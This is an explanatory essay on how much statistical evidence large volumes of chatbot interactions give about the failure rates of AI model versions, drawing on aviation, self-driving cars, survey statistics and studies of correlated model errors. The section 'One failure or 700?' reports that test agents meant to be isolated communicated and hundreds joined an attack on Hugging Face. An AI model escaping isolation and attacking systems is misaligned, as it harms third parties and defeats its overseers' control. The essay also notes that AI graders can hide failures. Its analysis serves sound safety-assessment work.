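For the working figure of 45 billion interactions per version, the bound is 3 / (4.5 × 10¹⁰), or about 6.7 × 10⁻¹¹, which is one failure in 15 billion interactions. If a single version handled all of ChatGPT's traffic for 90 days, roughly 2 × 10¹¹ interactions, the bound would be about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹.

If none of the Boeing 737 Next Generation's 144 million or so departures had ended in a hull loss, the bound would be about 2.1 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 48 million flights. (The aircraft's actual rate is nearly eight times higher.)

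The AI version's bound is about 300 times lower than the aircraft's, but most of that difference comes from the choice of unit, because a flight lasts hours and an interaction may last seconds. If we assume that an average interaction takes one minute and an average flight two hours, the version has 750 million hours of use and the aircraft 288 million. The bounds are then 4 × 10⁻⁹ and 1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, a difference of less than a factor of three.

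The failures also have to be equally severe. A hull loss can kill hundreds of people, whereas most bad answers waste a few minutes. We could count only AI failures that kill someone, but then most of the 45 billion interactions would no longer be relevant trials, because a request for something like a birthday poem is very unlikely to lead to a death, whatever the model writes.

Heavy traffic also doesn't reduce the number of failures that could still occur. If the failure rate were at its upper bound, another 45 billion interactions would produce three failures on average, and so would another 144 million flights. A busier system has a smaller upper bound per use, but it is used more often, and the two effects cancel out.

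### Why testing can't prove extreme reliability

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* whether anyone could show that software meets the strictest safety targets. The best-known target was fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for civil aircraft. This is less extreme than it sounds, because at that rate a single critical system would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

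Their calculation is Bayesian, which means that it starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. Suppose the rate is constant and the observer has no useful prior knowledge. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of getting through another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this is one half. After observing a thousand failure-free hours, an engineer can therefore claim only an even chance of another thousand. Claiming the same chance for a billion hours would require observing a billion first, but the fleet in the example would fly only about 100 million hours in 30 years.

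An observer who is already confident in a system needs less evidence, but that confidence must have a basis. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an engineer wants a median time to failure of a million hours but is willing to test for only a thousand hours. The engineer would essentially have to believe in the million hours before starting the test.

Finding and fixing faults has a similar limit. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command-and-control system that engineers tested and repaired after each failure. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Frequent faults tend to appear first, so those that remain are rarer, and removing each one improves the system less. In some large software systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running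 time.

If each interaction counts as a minute of operation, a widely used version of an AI model accumulates 5,000 years of operation in about five days and a billion hours in 120 days, faster than any aircraft fleet could. But 120 days is longer than the roughly 90 days in which a version gets most of its use.

Regulators in the early 1990s worked around the problem. British nuclear guidelines did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants that needed more safety had to use separate protection. Aviation authorities certified aircraft software based on how its makers had developed and checked it, without requiring a measured failure probability.

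### How many miles would a self-driving car need?

Self-driving cars raise the same question, and their failures are easier to compare with those of people. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a car would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

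That figure is a minimum, because it assumes no deaths. If the cars' death rate were similar to that of human drivers, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths to measure it to within 20%. The same hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to produce that many, which would take about 400 years. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no worse than that of human drivers.

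Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, recalculated the 275 million miles to include what engineers believed before the test. Suppose the engineers are 90% confident that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. The remaining 10% could be spread over many possible failure rates, and Zhao and colleagues choose the spread that gives the lowest confidence in the car's safety after the test. Here, that puts all the doubt at a rate barely worse than a human driver's, where failure-free driving reduces it least.

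The calculation is easiest to follow in odds. Ninety per cent confidence is odds of 9 to 1, and 95% is 19 to 1. After n miles without a death, the odds have grown by a factor of about

e^(n × (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰)).

If the engineers start with 90% confidence, their odds are 9 to 1. To reach 95% confidence, the odds must grow by a factor of 19/9, or about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. But if the engineers start with only 10% confidence, their odds are 1 to 9 and must grow by a factor of 171. That takes 476 million miles, considerably more than RAND's figure.

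Whether 69 million miles is enough depends on the reasons for the initial 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these reasons could include simple safety systems, separate from the car's machine learning, that engineers can verify by conventional methods. They also show that, after 43 deaths, their method requires 79 billion miles to demonstrate a death rate 20% lower than a human driver's, compared with 5 billion by RAND's method.

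In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback object to deliberately pessimistic assumptions because the resulting upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later predictions or decisions. They think it is "better to be candid than conservative" and favor using all the available information. But people can disagree widely about what that information implies for a new AI version, and if the version has had no failures, their starting beliefs largely determine their conclusions.

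Robotaxis have now driven almost the distance that RAND calculated. Waymo, the largest US operator, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that the count goes back to 2019, so it covers years of software changes, and that the cars drove only in selected cities where it rarely snows.

The miles were not free of deaths either. In September 2025, a motorcyclist died after hitting the back of a Waymo car, falling into the road and being struck by another car, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Waymo may not have been at fault, but RAND's benchmark counts deaths regardless of blame. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reports that Waymo still doesn't have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

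For common failures, a much smaller record was enough. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, studied 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Clubic reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* counted 89 Waymo crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would have reported them to the police. A count of 89 is large enough to estimate a rate, unlike a count of one or two deaths.

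### Which failures can a version rule out in time?

Similar conclusions about common failures take much less time to reach for an AI version. The table shows how long a version with 500 million interactions a day must run without a given failure before the 95% upper bound on its rate falls to each level.

| Upper bound on failure probability | Failure-free interactions needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
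| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 9 minutes |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 14 hours |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 6 days |
| 1 in 15 billion | 45 billion | 90 days |
| 1 in 100 billion | 300 billion | 600 days |

If a failure occurs once in a million interactions, users of this version will encounter it about 500 times on the first day. The developer has a good chance of hearing about it and correcting it while the version is still new.

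A failure with a probability of one in 100 billion per interaction would occur 0.45 times on average in 45 billion interactions. There is a 64% chance that it would not occur before the version's heaviest use is over. The developer may then replace the version without learning that it had the fault.

Less popular models take longer to reach each level in the table. A version with 5 million interactions a day needs 14 hours to reach the first level and 600 days to reach one in a billion, which is longer than most recent versions stay on sale.

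### When the calculation gives false confidence

The rule of three counts only failures that somebody detects, so a version with an apparently perfect record may have failed many times.

The amount of detail in the record also matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a car's safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger. As long as the monitor has not failed, it makes no difference whether the record would have distinguished between the two types of failure. After a single failure, an assessor who knows only that the monitor failed can regain confidence through enough failure-free use, but one who knows which type of failure occurred may never regain it under the most cautious assumptions. This is because a good monitor might almost never fail in that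 way.

Salako and Muhammad conclude that records without such details can make unsafe software look acceptable, even to someone trying to be cautious. Many chatbot records are even less detailed. For example, a user may give a thumbs-down because the answer was dangerous or just because it was boring.

A change in the operational profile can also invalidate the bound. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on who uses it and for what, and they knew of no method for converting a failure rate measured in one environment to another. An average can also hide differences between environments. In the insurance institute's study, Waymo's cars had far fewer crashes than human drivers overall, but 4% more in Austin.

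Chatbot users often find new uses for a model after its release. Suppose that 5% of a version's interactions in its last week of heavy use, or about 175 million, come from a new kind of task, such as controlling laboratory equipment. If none failed, the upper bound on the failure rate for the new task is about one in 58 million, more than 250 times weaker than the bound for the version as a whole. In the first hour of the new use, the version would have had almost no relevant record.

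### High-stakes interactions

Some dangerous situations make up a tiny share of traffic. A person may ask a chatbot whether a child who has swallowed something needs an ambulance, or an engineer may ask it to change the controls of a water plant. Suppose that a bad answer could cause a death in one interaction in ten million. A record of a billion interactions would then include only about 100 such cases. Nobody knows the true share, and it will differ between products.

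A version with 500 million interactions a day would have 50 high-stakes ones a day, and 4,500 in 90 days. If it handled all of them without a fatal mistake, the upper bound would be

3 / 4,500 ≈ 1 in 1,500.

The version could therefore have a one in 1,500 chance of failing each time a life is at stake, even though its overall record supports a bound of one in 15 billion. The overall bound describes the same risk, but it is much lower because it averages the 4,500 high-stakes interactions with nearly 45 billion others in which the failure could not have occurred.

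To show that the version fails in no more than one high-stakes interaction in 10,000, it would need 30,000 such interactions without a failure, which would take 600 days. To show that it fails in no more than one in a million, it would need 3 million, which would take about 164 years at the same level of use.

More high-stakes use would produce evidence faster, but it would also be more dangerous. If hospitals adopted the version and the high-stakes share of its use rose tenfold, the overall rate of fatal failures could rise tenfold even if its weights stayed the same.

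Littlewood and Strigini note that failures of flight controls are most likely to endanger an aircraft during take-off and landing. Every complete flight includes both, so 144 million flights provide 144 million tests of each. Chatbots differ because few of their interactions test the behaviour that matters most in an emergency.

### Failures that take months to appear

Other failures depend on how long the same person or organisation has been using a model, and can happen without a single bad answer. A student may gradually lose the ability to write without help. A company may stop checking the model's work after six months of good results, or let go of the employees who knew how to check it.

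Adding users can't reveal an effect before it has had time to develop. If 100 million people use a version for 90 days, they accumulate about 25 million person-years of use, but nobody has used it for six months. Their use provides no evidence about an effect that takes six months to develop, just as operating a large fleet of young aircraft provides little evidence about metal fatigue.

Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voice styles, and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day reported greater loneliness and emotional dependence on it, and socialised less. But participants chose how much to use it beyond a daily minimum, so loneliness may have led to heavier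 use rather than the reverse.

In a smaller, four-month study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without help, and recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions, and many of its members could not accurately quote from essays they had just written. Only 18 people returned for a final session, too few to establish a lasting effect. In that session, those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and those who had written unaided used it.

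Four weeks is about as long as the shortest recent period between changes to ChatGPT's default model, and four months is longer than any recent gap between OpenAI's flagship models. Researchers also need time to recruit participants, analyse the results and publish them. Both studies used GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's main model for nearly 15 months, and they appeared before GPT-5 replaced it. A similar study of a model released in late 2026 would probably appear after most users had switched to another model.

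People may use one chatbot product for years while its developer keeps changing the version. A long study of those users could reveal harm from the product, but it would be hard to tell which version caused it, or whether the cause was something all the versions shared.

Some failures go undiscovered for months. A model may write a program with a security flaw that nobody exploits until months later, or make an accounting error that an auditor finds at the end of the year. Suppose people discover half of such failures within 180 days and half of the remainder in each further 180 days. After 90 days of steady use, they would have discovered only about 15% of the failures that had happened. The record of 45 billion interactions would then provide about as much evidence as 7 billion with immediate detection, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be one in 2.3 billion instead of one in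 15 billion.

Evidence about this kind of failure keeps improving after the version is retired, provided that someone recorded which version did the work. But that evidence comes too late to protect most of the people who used the version.

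## How many independent trials do billions of interactions contain?

Two trials are independent if the result of one gives no information about the result of the other. The upper bounds in the previous section assumed that all interactions with a version are independent. Real interactions are often correlated, so a billion of them may provide much less evidence than a billion independent trials would.

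### Why interactions are correlated

One reason is repetition. Many people ask a chatbot the same questions, and a company's software may send it the same instructions a million times with only a name or number changed. The model chooses its words partly at random, so its replies vary, but its mistakes tend to recur. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open-weight models judge whether answers to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer. Each model judged each answer ten times. When half of the answers were correct, ten judgments of one answer carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent judgments. However many times a model judged the same answer, its judgments could not have carried more information than two independent ones.

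Messages within a conversation are also related, because the model's earlier replies become part of its input. If the model misreads a contract in its second reply, the next twenty may repeat the misreading. Faults in the surrounding software can affect many conversations at once, as OpenAI's image-encoding bug did in September 2026.

All copies of a version also share the same weights, so even a trillion interactions with them are a sample of only one version. This makes it harder to draw conclusions about other versions, but it doesn't interfere with estimating the sampled version's own failure rate, which is a property of those weights.

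Finally, copies may act together. Developers increasingly use models as agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools. If agents can communicate, one agent's failure can cause others to fail.

### One failure or 700?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a contractor from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

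If each agent is a trial, the test had 700 failures in 1,200 trials, a failure rate of 58% with a margin of error of less than three percentage points. If the whole test is one trial, it had one failure, and the true rate could be almost anything above 2.5%.

The second count is better for estimating how likely another large test is to end in an attack, because the agents influenced one another and were in similar situations. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* quotes Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress as saying that giving the models about 200 impossible tasks essentially triggered the incident. Many copies might have reacted similarly to such tasks even without communicating. For the same reasons, the 500 or so agents that did not join are not 500 independent successes.

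The number 700 is still useful as a measure of the attack's scale, and it means that more than half of the agents in contact with one another took part. To prevent a repeat, an engineer needs a third number, the count of distinct faults that contributed, which could be one or several.

The investigators could not have known in advance what to count as one independent trial. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that she began the investigation thinking a few agents might have broken out separately. Three separate breakouts would have been better evidence of a general tendency than 700 agents joining one attack. She also knew that more than one OpenAI model was involved, so the incident does not belong to only one version's record.

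### Kish's formula

The survey statistician Leslie Kish worked on a similar problem. Suppose interviewers question ten people in each of 100 households. They get 1,000 answers, but people who live together often have similar opinions, so the survey is less informative than 1,000 interviews with unrelated people. Kish's formula gives the effective number of trials:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of observations, m is the number in each group, and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between two observations from the same group. If ρ is 0, belonging to the same group makes no difference. If ρ is 1, everyone in a group gives the same answer. With ρ = 0.2, the 1,000 interviews are worth

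1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 357 independent ones.

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how much the average would change if the researchers repeated the survey. If each observation has variance σ², the average of m independent observations has variance σ²/m. Correlation adds ρσ² for each ordered pair of observations, and there are m(m − 1) such pairs. The variance of the average becomes

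(mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²) / m² = (σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The factor in the last brackets, called the design effect, shows how many times less informative the observations are than independent ones.

The groups could be sets of nearly identical requests. Suppose that a version's 45 billion interactions consist of a billion different requests, each made 45 times, and that ρ is 0.7, which is within the range Zhang and Martinez measured. The design effect is then about 32, and the effective number of trials is 1.4 billion. If none of the interactions failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be roughly one in 470 million, instead of the one in 15 billion that independent trials would give. The amount of repetition here is a guess.

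The groups can also be versions. With k versions and m interactions for each, n equals km. As m grows, the effective number of trials approaches

k / ρ.

The number of versions limits how much we can learn from the record about versions in general, so once each version has been used heavily, further use adds almost nothing.

### The formula for rare failures

For a rare failure, ρ is usually tiny, because nearly every interaction succeeds whichever version handles it. The size of ρ depends on how much the versions' failure rates differ.

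Let μ be the average failure rate across versions, and let v be the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the rates divided by their average. The variance between versions is then (vμ)². The variance of a single interaction's outcome, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0, is μ(1 − μ), which is almost exactly μ when failures are rare. The correlation is the ratio of the two:

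ρ ≈ (vμ)² / μ = μv²

The effective number of interactions therefore approaches k / (μv²). Multiplying it by μ gives the effective number of observed failures:

k / v²

The average failure rate has cancelled out, so a large difference between versions limits the evidence even if failures are extremely rare.

Suppose there are 20 versions, the average failure rate is one in a billion, and v is 3. The table shows how the evidence grows with use.

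| Interactions per version | Expected failures in all 20 | Effective number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 | 1.1 |
| 1 billion | 20 | 2.0 |
| 45 billion | 900 | 2.2 |
| 200 billion | 4,000 | 2.2 |

At 500 million interactions a day, a version reaches the one billion interactions in the second row in two days. Using all 20 versions 200 times as much would bring the total to 4 × 10¹² interactions. The number of failures would rise from 20 to 4,000, but this would add little information about the average version.

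For example, suppose one version in ten has a flaw that makes it fail once in 100 million interactions, and the other nine never fail in this way. The average failure rate is one in a billion, and v is exactly 3. Among 20 versions, we would expect two to have the flaw, and each of those would fail about 2,000 times in 200 billion interactions. An engineer could estimate both failure rates very accurately but would still have only two examples of a flawed version.

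The total would also depend heavily on chance. There is a 12% probability that none of the 20 versions has the flaw, in which case nobody would see a failure, and a 13% probability that four or more have it, which would produce at least 8,000 failures.

The limit is higher if versions are more alike. With v = 1, the 20 versions could provide up to 20 effective failures, and with v = 0.5, up to 80. If every version had exactly the same failure rate, v would be zero and there would be no limit, so the industry's billions of interactions would add up to experience with what is statistically a single design. But v is hard to measure for serious failures, because most versions have few or none.

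### The current version and the next one

An engineer may want to know how often the current version fails, or how likely the next version is to have a serious flaw. The billions of interactions with the current version provide direct evidence on the first question because they all involve the same weights. If the interactions are close to independent and the mix of requests stays the same, the rule of three applies.

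The second question is about the process that produces versions. Each finished version is one trial of that process. Suppose a developer has released 20 versions and none has turned out to have a serious flaw. Assuming that every version had the same probability q of being flawed, we can find the 95% upper bound as before, by solving (1 − q)²⁰ = 0.05:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

It doesn't matter whether each version handled a million interactions or a trillion, provided that any serious flaw would have appeared.

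Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way to turn such a record into a single estimate, which he illustrated with the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. If s of k trials had a certain result, Laplace's rule gives the probability that the next one will have it as

(s + 1) / (k + 2).

After 20 versions with no serious flaw, Laplace's rule gives a 1/22 chance, or about 4.5%, that the next version has one. This is lower than the 14% upper bound because it is an average over the possible values of q. The rule assumes that every value of q from 0 to 1 was equally likely before the first trial, so it gives the first version a 50% chance of being flawed. An assessor who began with more confidence in the versions would end up with a lower estimate.

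Under the same assumption, the probability that the next 20 versions will all be clean is 21/41, or about 51%. This resembles Littlewood and Strigini's result, with versions in place of hours of operation.

Progress on this second question is slow. Bringing the upper bound down to 1% would take 299 clean versions in a row, or about 61 years at OpenAI's median of 75 days between flagships.

Short service lives make the evidence weaker still. For example, a failure that occurs on average once in 100 billion interactions has only a 36% chance of appearing during a version's 45 billion interactions. If all serious flaws were this hard to find, 20 apparently clean versions would leave an upper bound of about 38%, instead of 14%, on the chance that the next one is flawed. Heavier use would make a clean record stronger evidence that a version has no serious flaws.

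### Are versions exchangeable?

Both the 14% bound and Laplace's rule treat versions as exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Under this assumption, a single flawed version is as likely to be the first in the series as the last.

Rising capability is a reason to doubt it. A model that can only answer questions can't damage a company's database, whatever its faults, but one that works for hours with access to the database can. If only the latest 5 of the 20 versions could do such work, the record contains 5 trials for flaws that matter only in long unsupervised tasks. The upper bound is then 45%, and Laplace's rule gives 1/7.

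Risk could also change gradually. If each version is 10% more likely to have a serious flaw than the one before, the upper bound for the twenty-first after 20 clean versions is 32%. If developers learn from their mistakes and each version is 10% less likely to be flawed, the bound is about 4%. If the probability doubles with each version, the record provides no upper bound, because there would be a 29% chance that the first 20 were all clean even if the twenty-first were certain to be flawed.

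An assessor can't tell from a clean record which of these trends is right, because it contains no failures whose timing could show a trend. The assessor has to use other evidence, such as minor failures, pre-release test results, or what the new version can do that older ones couldn't.

Many versions are also closely related. Suppose the 20 versions come from five base models, with four versions from each, and that the correlation between versions of the same base model is 0.5. By Kish's formula, the 20 versions count as 20 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 8 independent versions. Eight clean versions would give an upper bound of about 31%.

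### When clean tests lower confidence

If trials are independent, as is usually assumed, more failure-free use always strengthens the evidence that a system is reliable. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, found that this holds even for an assessor who makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with the evidence. But it may not hold for someone who doubts that the trials are independent.

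*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2023) uses a model that Jerome Klotz published in 1973 to represent this doubt. The model has two unknowns: x, the probability that a test fails, and λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is greater than x, failures tend to cluster, and so do successes. In the extreme case, λ is 1 and every test has the same result as the first, so the chance of passing them all is 1 − x, however many tests there are.

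Tests might behave like this for ordinary reasons. They may all be too easy, or the people or software checking the results may be unable to recognise the failure.

In a second paper, Salako and Zhao (2024), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who wants to show that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 uses. A simplified version of their calculation has three possibilities, with these probabilities before testing:

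- 75%: the system fails once in 100,000 uses, and the tests are independent.
- 20%: the system fails slightly more than once in 10,000 uses, and the tests are independent.
- 5%: the system fails slightly more than once in 10,000 uses, but all the tests have the same result.

The table compares this assessor with one who has no doubts about independence and gives the second possibility 25%.

| Tests without a failure | Confidence if independence is certain | Confidence with a 5% doubt |
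|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 40,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 270,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 1 million | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

At first, clean tests count against the second possibility, and confidence rises. Later they also count against the first, because even a system that fails once in 100,000 uses should fail about ten times in a million. A perfect record is then likely only under the third possibility, so the assessor should suspect the tests. A widely used AI version reaches a million interactions in about three minutes.

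This collapse depends on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The assessor in the example does not allow for a system much better than one failure in 100,000 uses, though such a system would explain the perfect record just as well. In Salako and Zhao's nuclear example, the assessor thinks a simple safety system may have no faults. Clean tests then never lower confidence, but they can't raise it to 100%. If the 75% in the example above referred to a fault-free system, confidence would rise to about 94% and stay there, because no number of clean tests can distinguish a perfect system from tests that always pass.

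Salako and Zhao don't extend this assumption to self-driving cars, because the cars' machine learning is imperfect. A large language model as a whole isn't fault-free either, but an assessor might reasonably believe that a version can't produce one particular failure, especially if the product it runs in doesn't give it the tools that failure would require.

A few failures, such as two in a million tests, can be reassuring because they show that the tests don't all have the same result and that the checks can detect a failure. With enough further successes, confidence can approach certainty. But each failure greatly increases the number of successes needed, and testing may still be futile if the assessor had strong doubts at the start. For example, if the failures are isolated and the assessor began at least as confident that the tests were positively correlated as that the system met its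 goal, confidence stays at zero on the most cautious reading.

Even a very small doubt about independence can matter. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a system passes 100,000 tests. An assessor who assumes the tests are independent can be 99% confident that the system fails no more than about once in 21,000 uses. With a 0.35% doubt about independence, the assessor can be 99% confident only that it fails no more than once in 10 uses, a bound about 2,000 times weaker. Suspecting that successes and failures alternate more than they would by chance makes almost no difference, because a long run without failures is evidence against that pattern.

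An AI developer would reduce this kind of doubt more by checking whether users and monitoring software can recognise known failures than by collecting more thumbs-up ratings, which would help little.

### Do different models make the same errors?

If models from different developers failed independently, a good record across several of them would be stronger evidence than the same amount of use of one model, but several recent studies have found that these models' errors overlap considerably.

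*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models agreed more when they came from the same company, shared an architecture or were more accurate.

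A Meta model and an extension of it that could also process images gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. This fits the idea that a model's mistakes often carry over to closely related versions. But Kim and colleagues also found nearly complete agreement between a Google model and one from the company Writer, although they knew of no published connection between the two. Models with different names and developers are therefore not necessarily independent.

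Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied Kish's formula to nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent ones.

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. All nine models were wrong about 51 of the sentence pairs. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong about fewer than one. Some of the 51 may not have been real mistakes, because Kohli used the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer and took a third of the pairs from those on which people disagreed most.

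*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula directly compares the variance of average errors only if the models' error variances are equal. Kohli's models had nearly equal error variances, since they were wrong between 28% and 36% of the time.

Results are similar on other kinds of tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made predictions on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By Kish's formula, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly.

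*SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for products in online shops. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, and the 21 combinations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Some pairs within a family may differ only in their prompts, so the 0.53 figure doesn't measure the correlation between successive model versions.

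If serious flaws were correlated as strongly as these ordinary errors, clean records from seven developers would be worth about 2.3 independent ones. The true number could be lower, because developers train on much of the same public text and may all miss the same rare danger, or higher, because a flaw that comes from one company's post-training may not occur elsewhere. The studies measured wrong answers to shared questions, and a question can be hard for every model without revealing a dangerous flaw in any of them.

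Correlation also has a benefit. If two versions nearly always share their flaws, the second adds little evidence about AI models in general, but the flaws found in the first help predict those in the second. Twenty near-copies may be very useful for predicting the flaws of the twenty-first, even if they are a narrow sample of possible designs.

Shared errors can also hide failures. Many developers use one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially models from the judge's own company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. A record graded this way could appear free of failures for the kind of reason that Salako and Zhao's assessor worries about.

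### Counting distinct failure modes

A developer with thousands of failure reports may want to know how many different things are going wrong, and how much remains to be discovered. A method that Alan Turing devised during his wartime code-breaking, and that his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953, gives a simple answer to the second question. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next failure will be of a new kind is

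N₁ / N,

where N is the number of failures observed and N₁ is the number of failure modes that have occurred exactly once.

Suppose engineers investigate 100 randomly chosen failures of one version and sort them by cause.

| Failure mode | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Invented source | 45 |
| Arithmetic error | 25 |
| Outdated fact | 12 |
| Misread table | 6 |
| Ignored instruction | 4 |
| Wrong unit | 2 |
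| Reply in the wrong language | 2 |
| Four other modes, once each | 4 |

The engineers have found 11 modes in 100 failures, four of them only once, so the estimated chance that the next failure will have a new mode is 4%. This is the chance that a failure picked at random from the list has a mode that appears nowhere in the other 99.

If one interaction in 10,000 fails, a version with 500 million interactions a day has about 50,000 failures a day. About 2,000 of them would come from modes that the engineers have not yet seen. These failures could all belong to one fairly common mode or to hundreds of rare ones. A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the minimum number of unseen modes as N₁² / (2N₂), where N₁ is the number of modes seen exactly once and N₂ the number seen exactly twice. Here that is 16/4, or four.

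Neither estimate measures how serious the unseen modes are. A mode that causes one failure in a million will hardly affect the 4%, even if it is the only one that can kill someone. The estimates also apply only to the version and the mix of requests that produced the sample, since a new version may lose some modes and gain others.

Good–Turing estimates also depend on what counts as one failure. Suppose 700 agents then take part in a single attack, and the engineers record it as 700 failures of one new mode. The estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new mode falls from 4% to 4/800, or 0.5%, as if the attack had shown that little was left to discover. If they record the attack as one failure, its mode has occurred once, so the estimate rises to 5/101, or about 5%.

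## How much does a good record with one version say about the next?

Suppose a version handles 45 billion interactions without a particular failure before its developer replaces it. One crude approach gives the new version full credit for that record, so an assessor could use the rule of three to claim on release day that it fails no more than once in 15 billion interactions. The other crude approach gives no credit, so the new version starts with no upper bound on its failure rate.

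Giving a new version full credit for the old version's record ignores the chance that the change itself introduced a failure, as the addition of MCAS did on the Boeing 737 MAX, but giving it no credit discards evidence that is usually relevant. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) acknowledge in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that a small change can make a system far less reliable, but they say this is rare. They think the old record still counts as evidence, and that the hard part is working out how much it counts.

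### How safety standards treat a changed system

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that protect people from industrial hazards, such as the controls that shut down a chemical plant. Manufacturers normally comply by using the standard's methods to develop a component. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* describes an alternative, route 2S, for components developed another way that have a long record of safe operation. According to Salako and colleagues, such a proven-in-use record has to come from an identical system used under identical conditions, so a good record from a slightly different version doesn't count.

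An annex to the standard suggests how much failure-free use is enough. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces its figures, including some for 95% confidence. Level 4 is the strictest. A demand is an occasion when the system has to act.

| Safety level | Failure-free demands, for systems that act only when needed | Failure-free hours, for systems that run continuously |
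|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 3 million |
| 2 | 3,000 | 30 million |
| 3 | 30,000 | 300 million |
| 4 | 300,000 | 3 billion |

These figures follow from the rule of three. A version with 500 million interactions a day would pass 300,000 in under a minute. If each interaction counted as a minute of continuous operation, the version would take 360 days to reach 3 billion hours, and changing its weights would reset the count.

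Some specialists consider the rules unworkable for software. *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* (Martyn, 2013) quotes a message from Peter Bernard Ladkin reporting that many of the people maintaining the standard found its criteria unsatisfactory, and that there was a general feeling that the statistical approach needed too much data. The standard's publisher later issued a separate technical specification on reusing existing software in safety functions (IEC, 2016).

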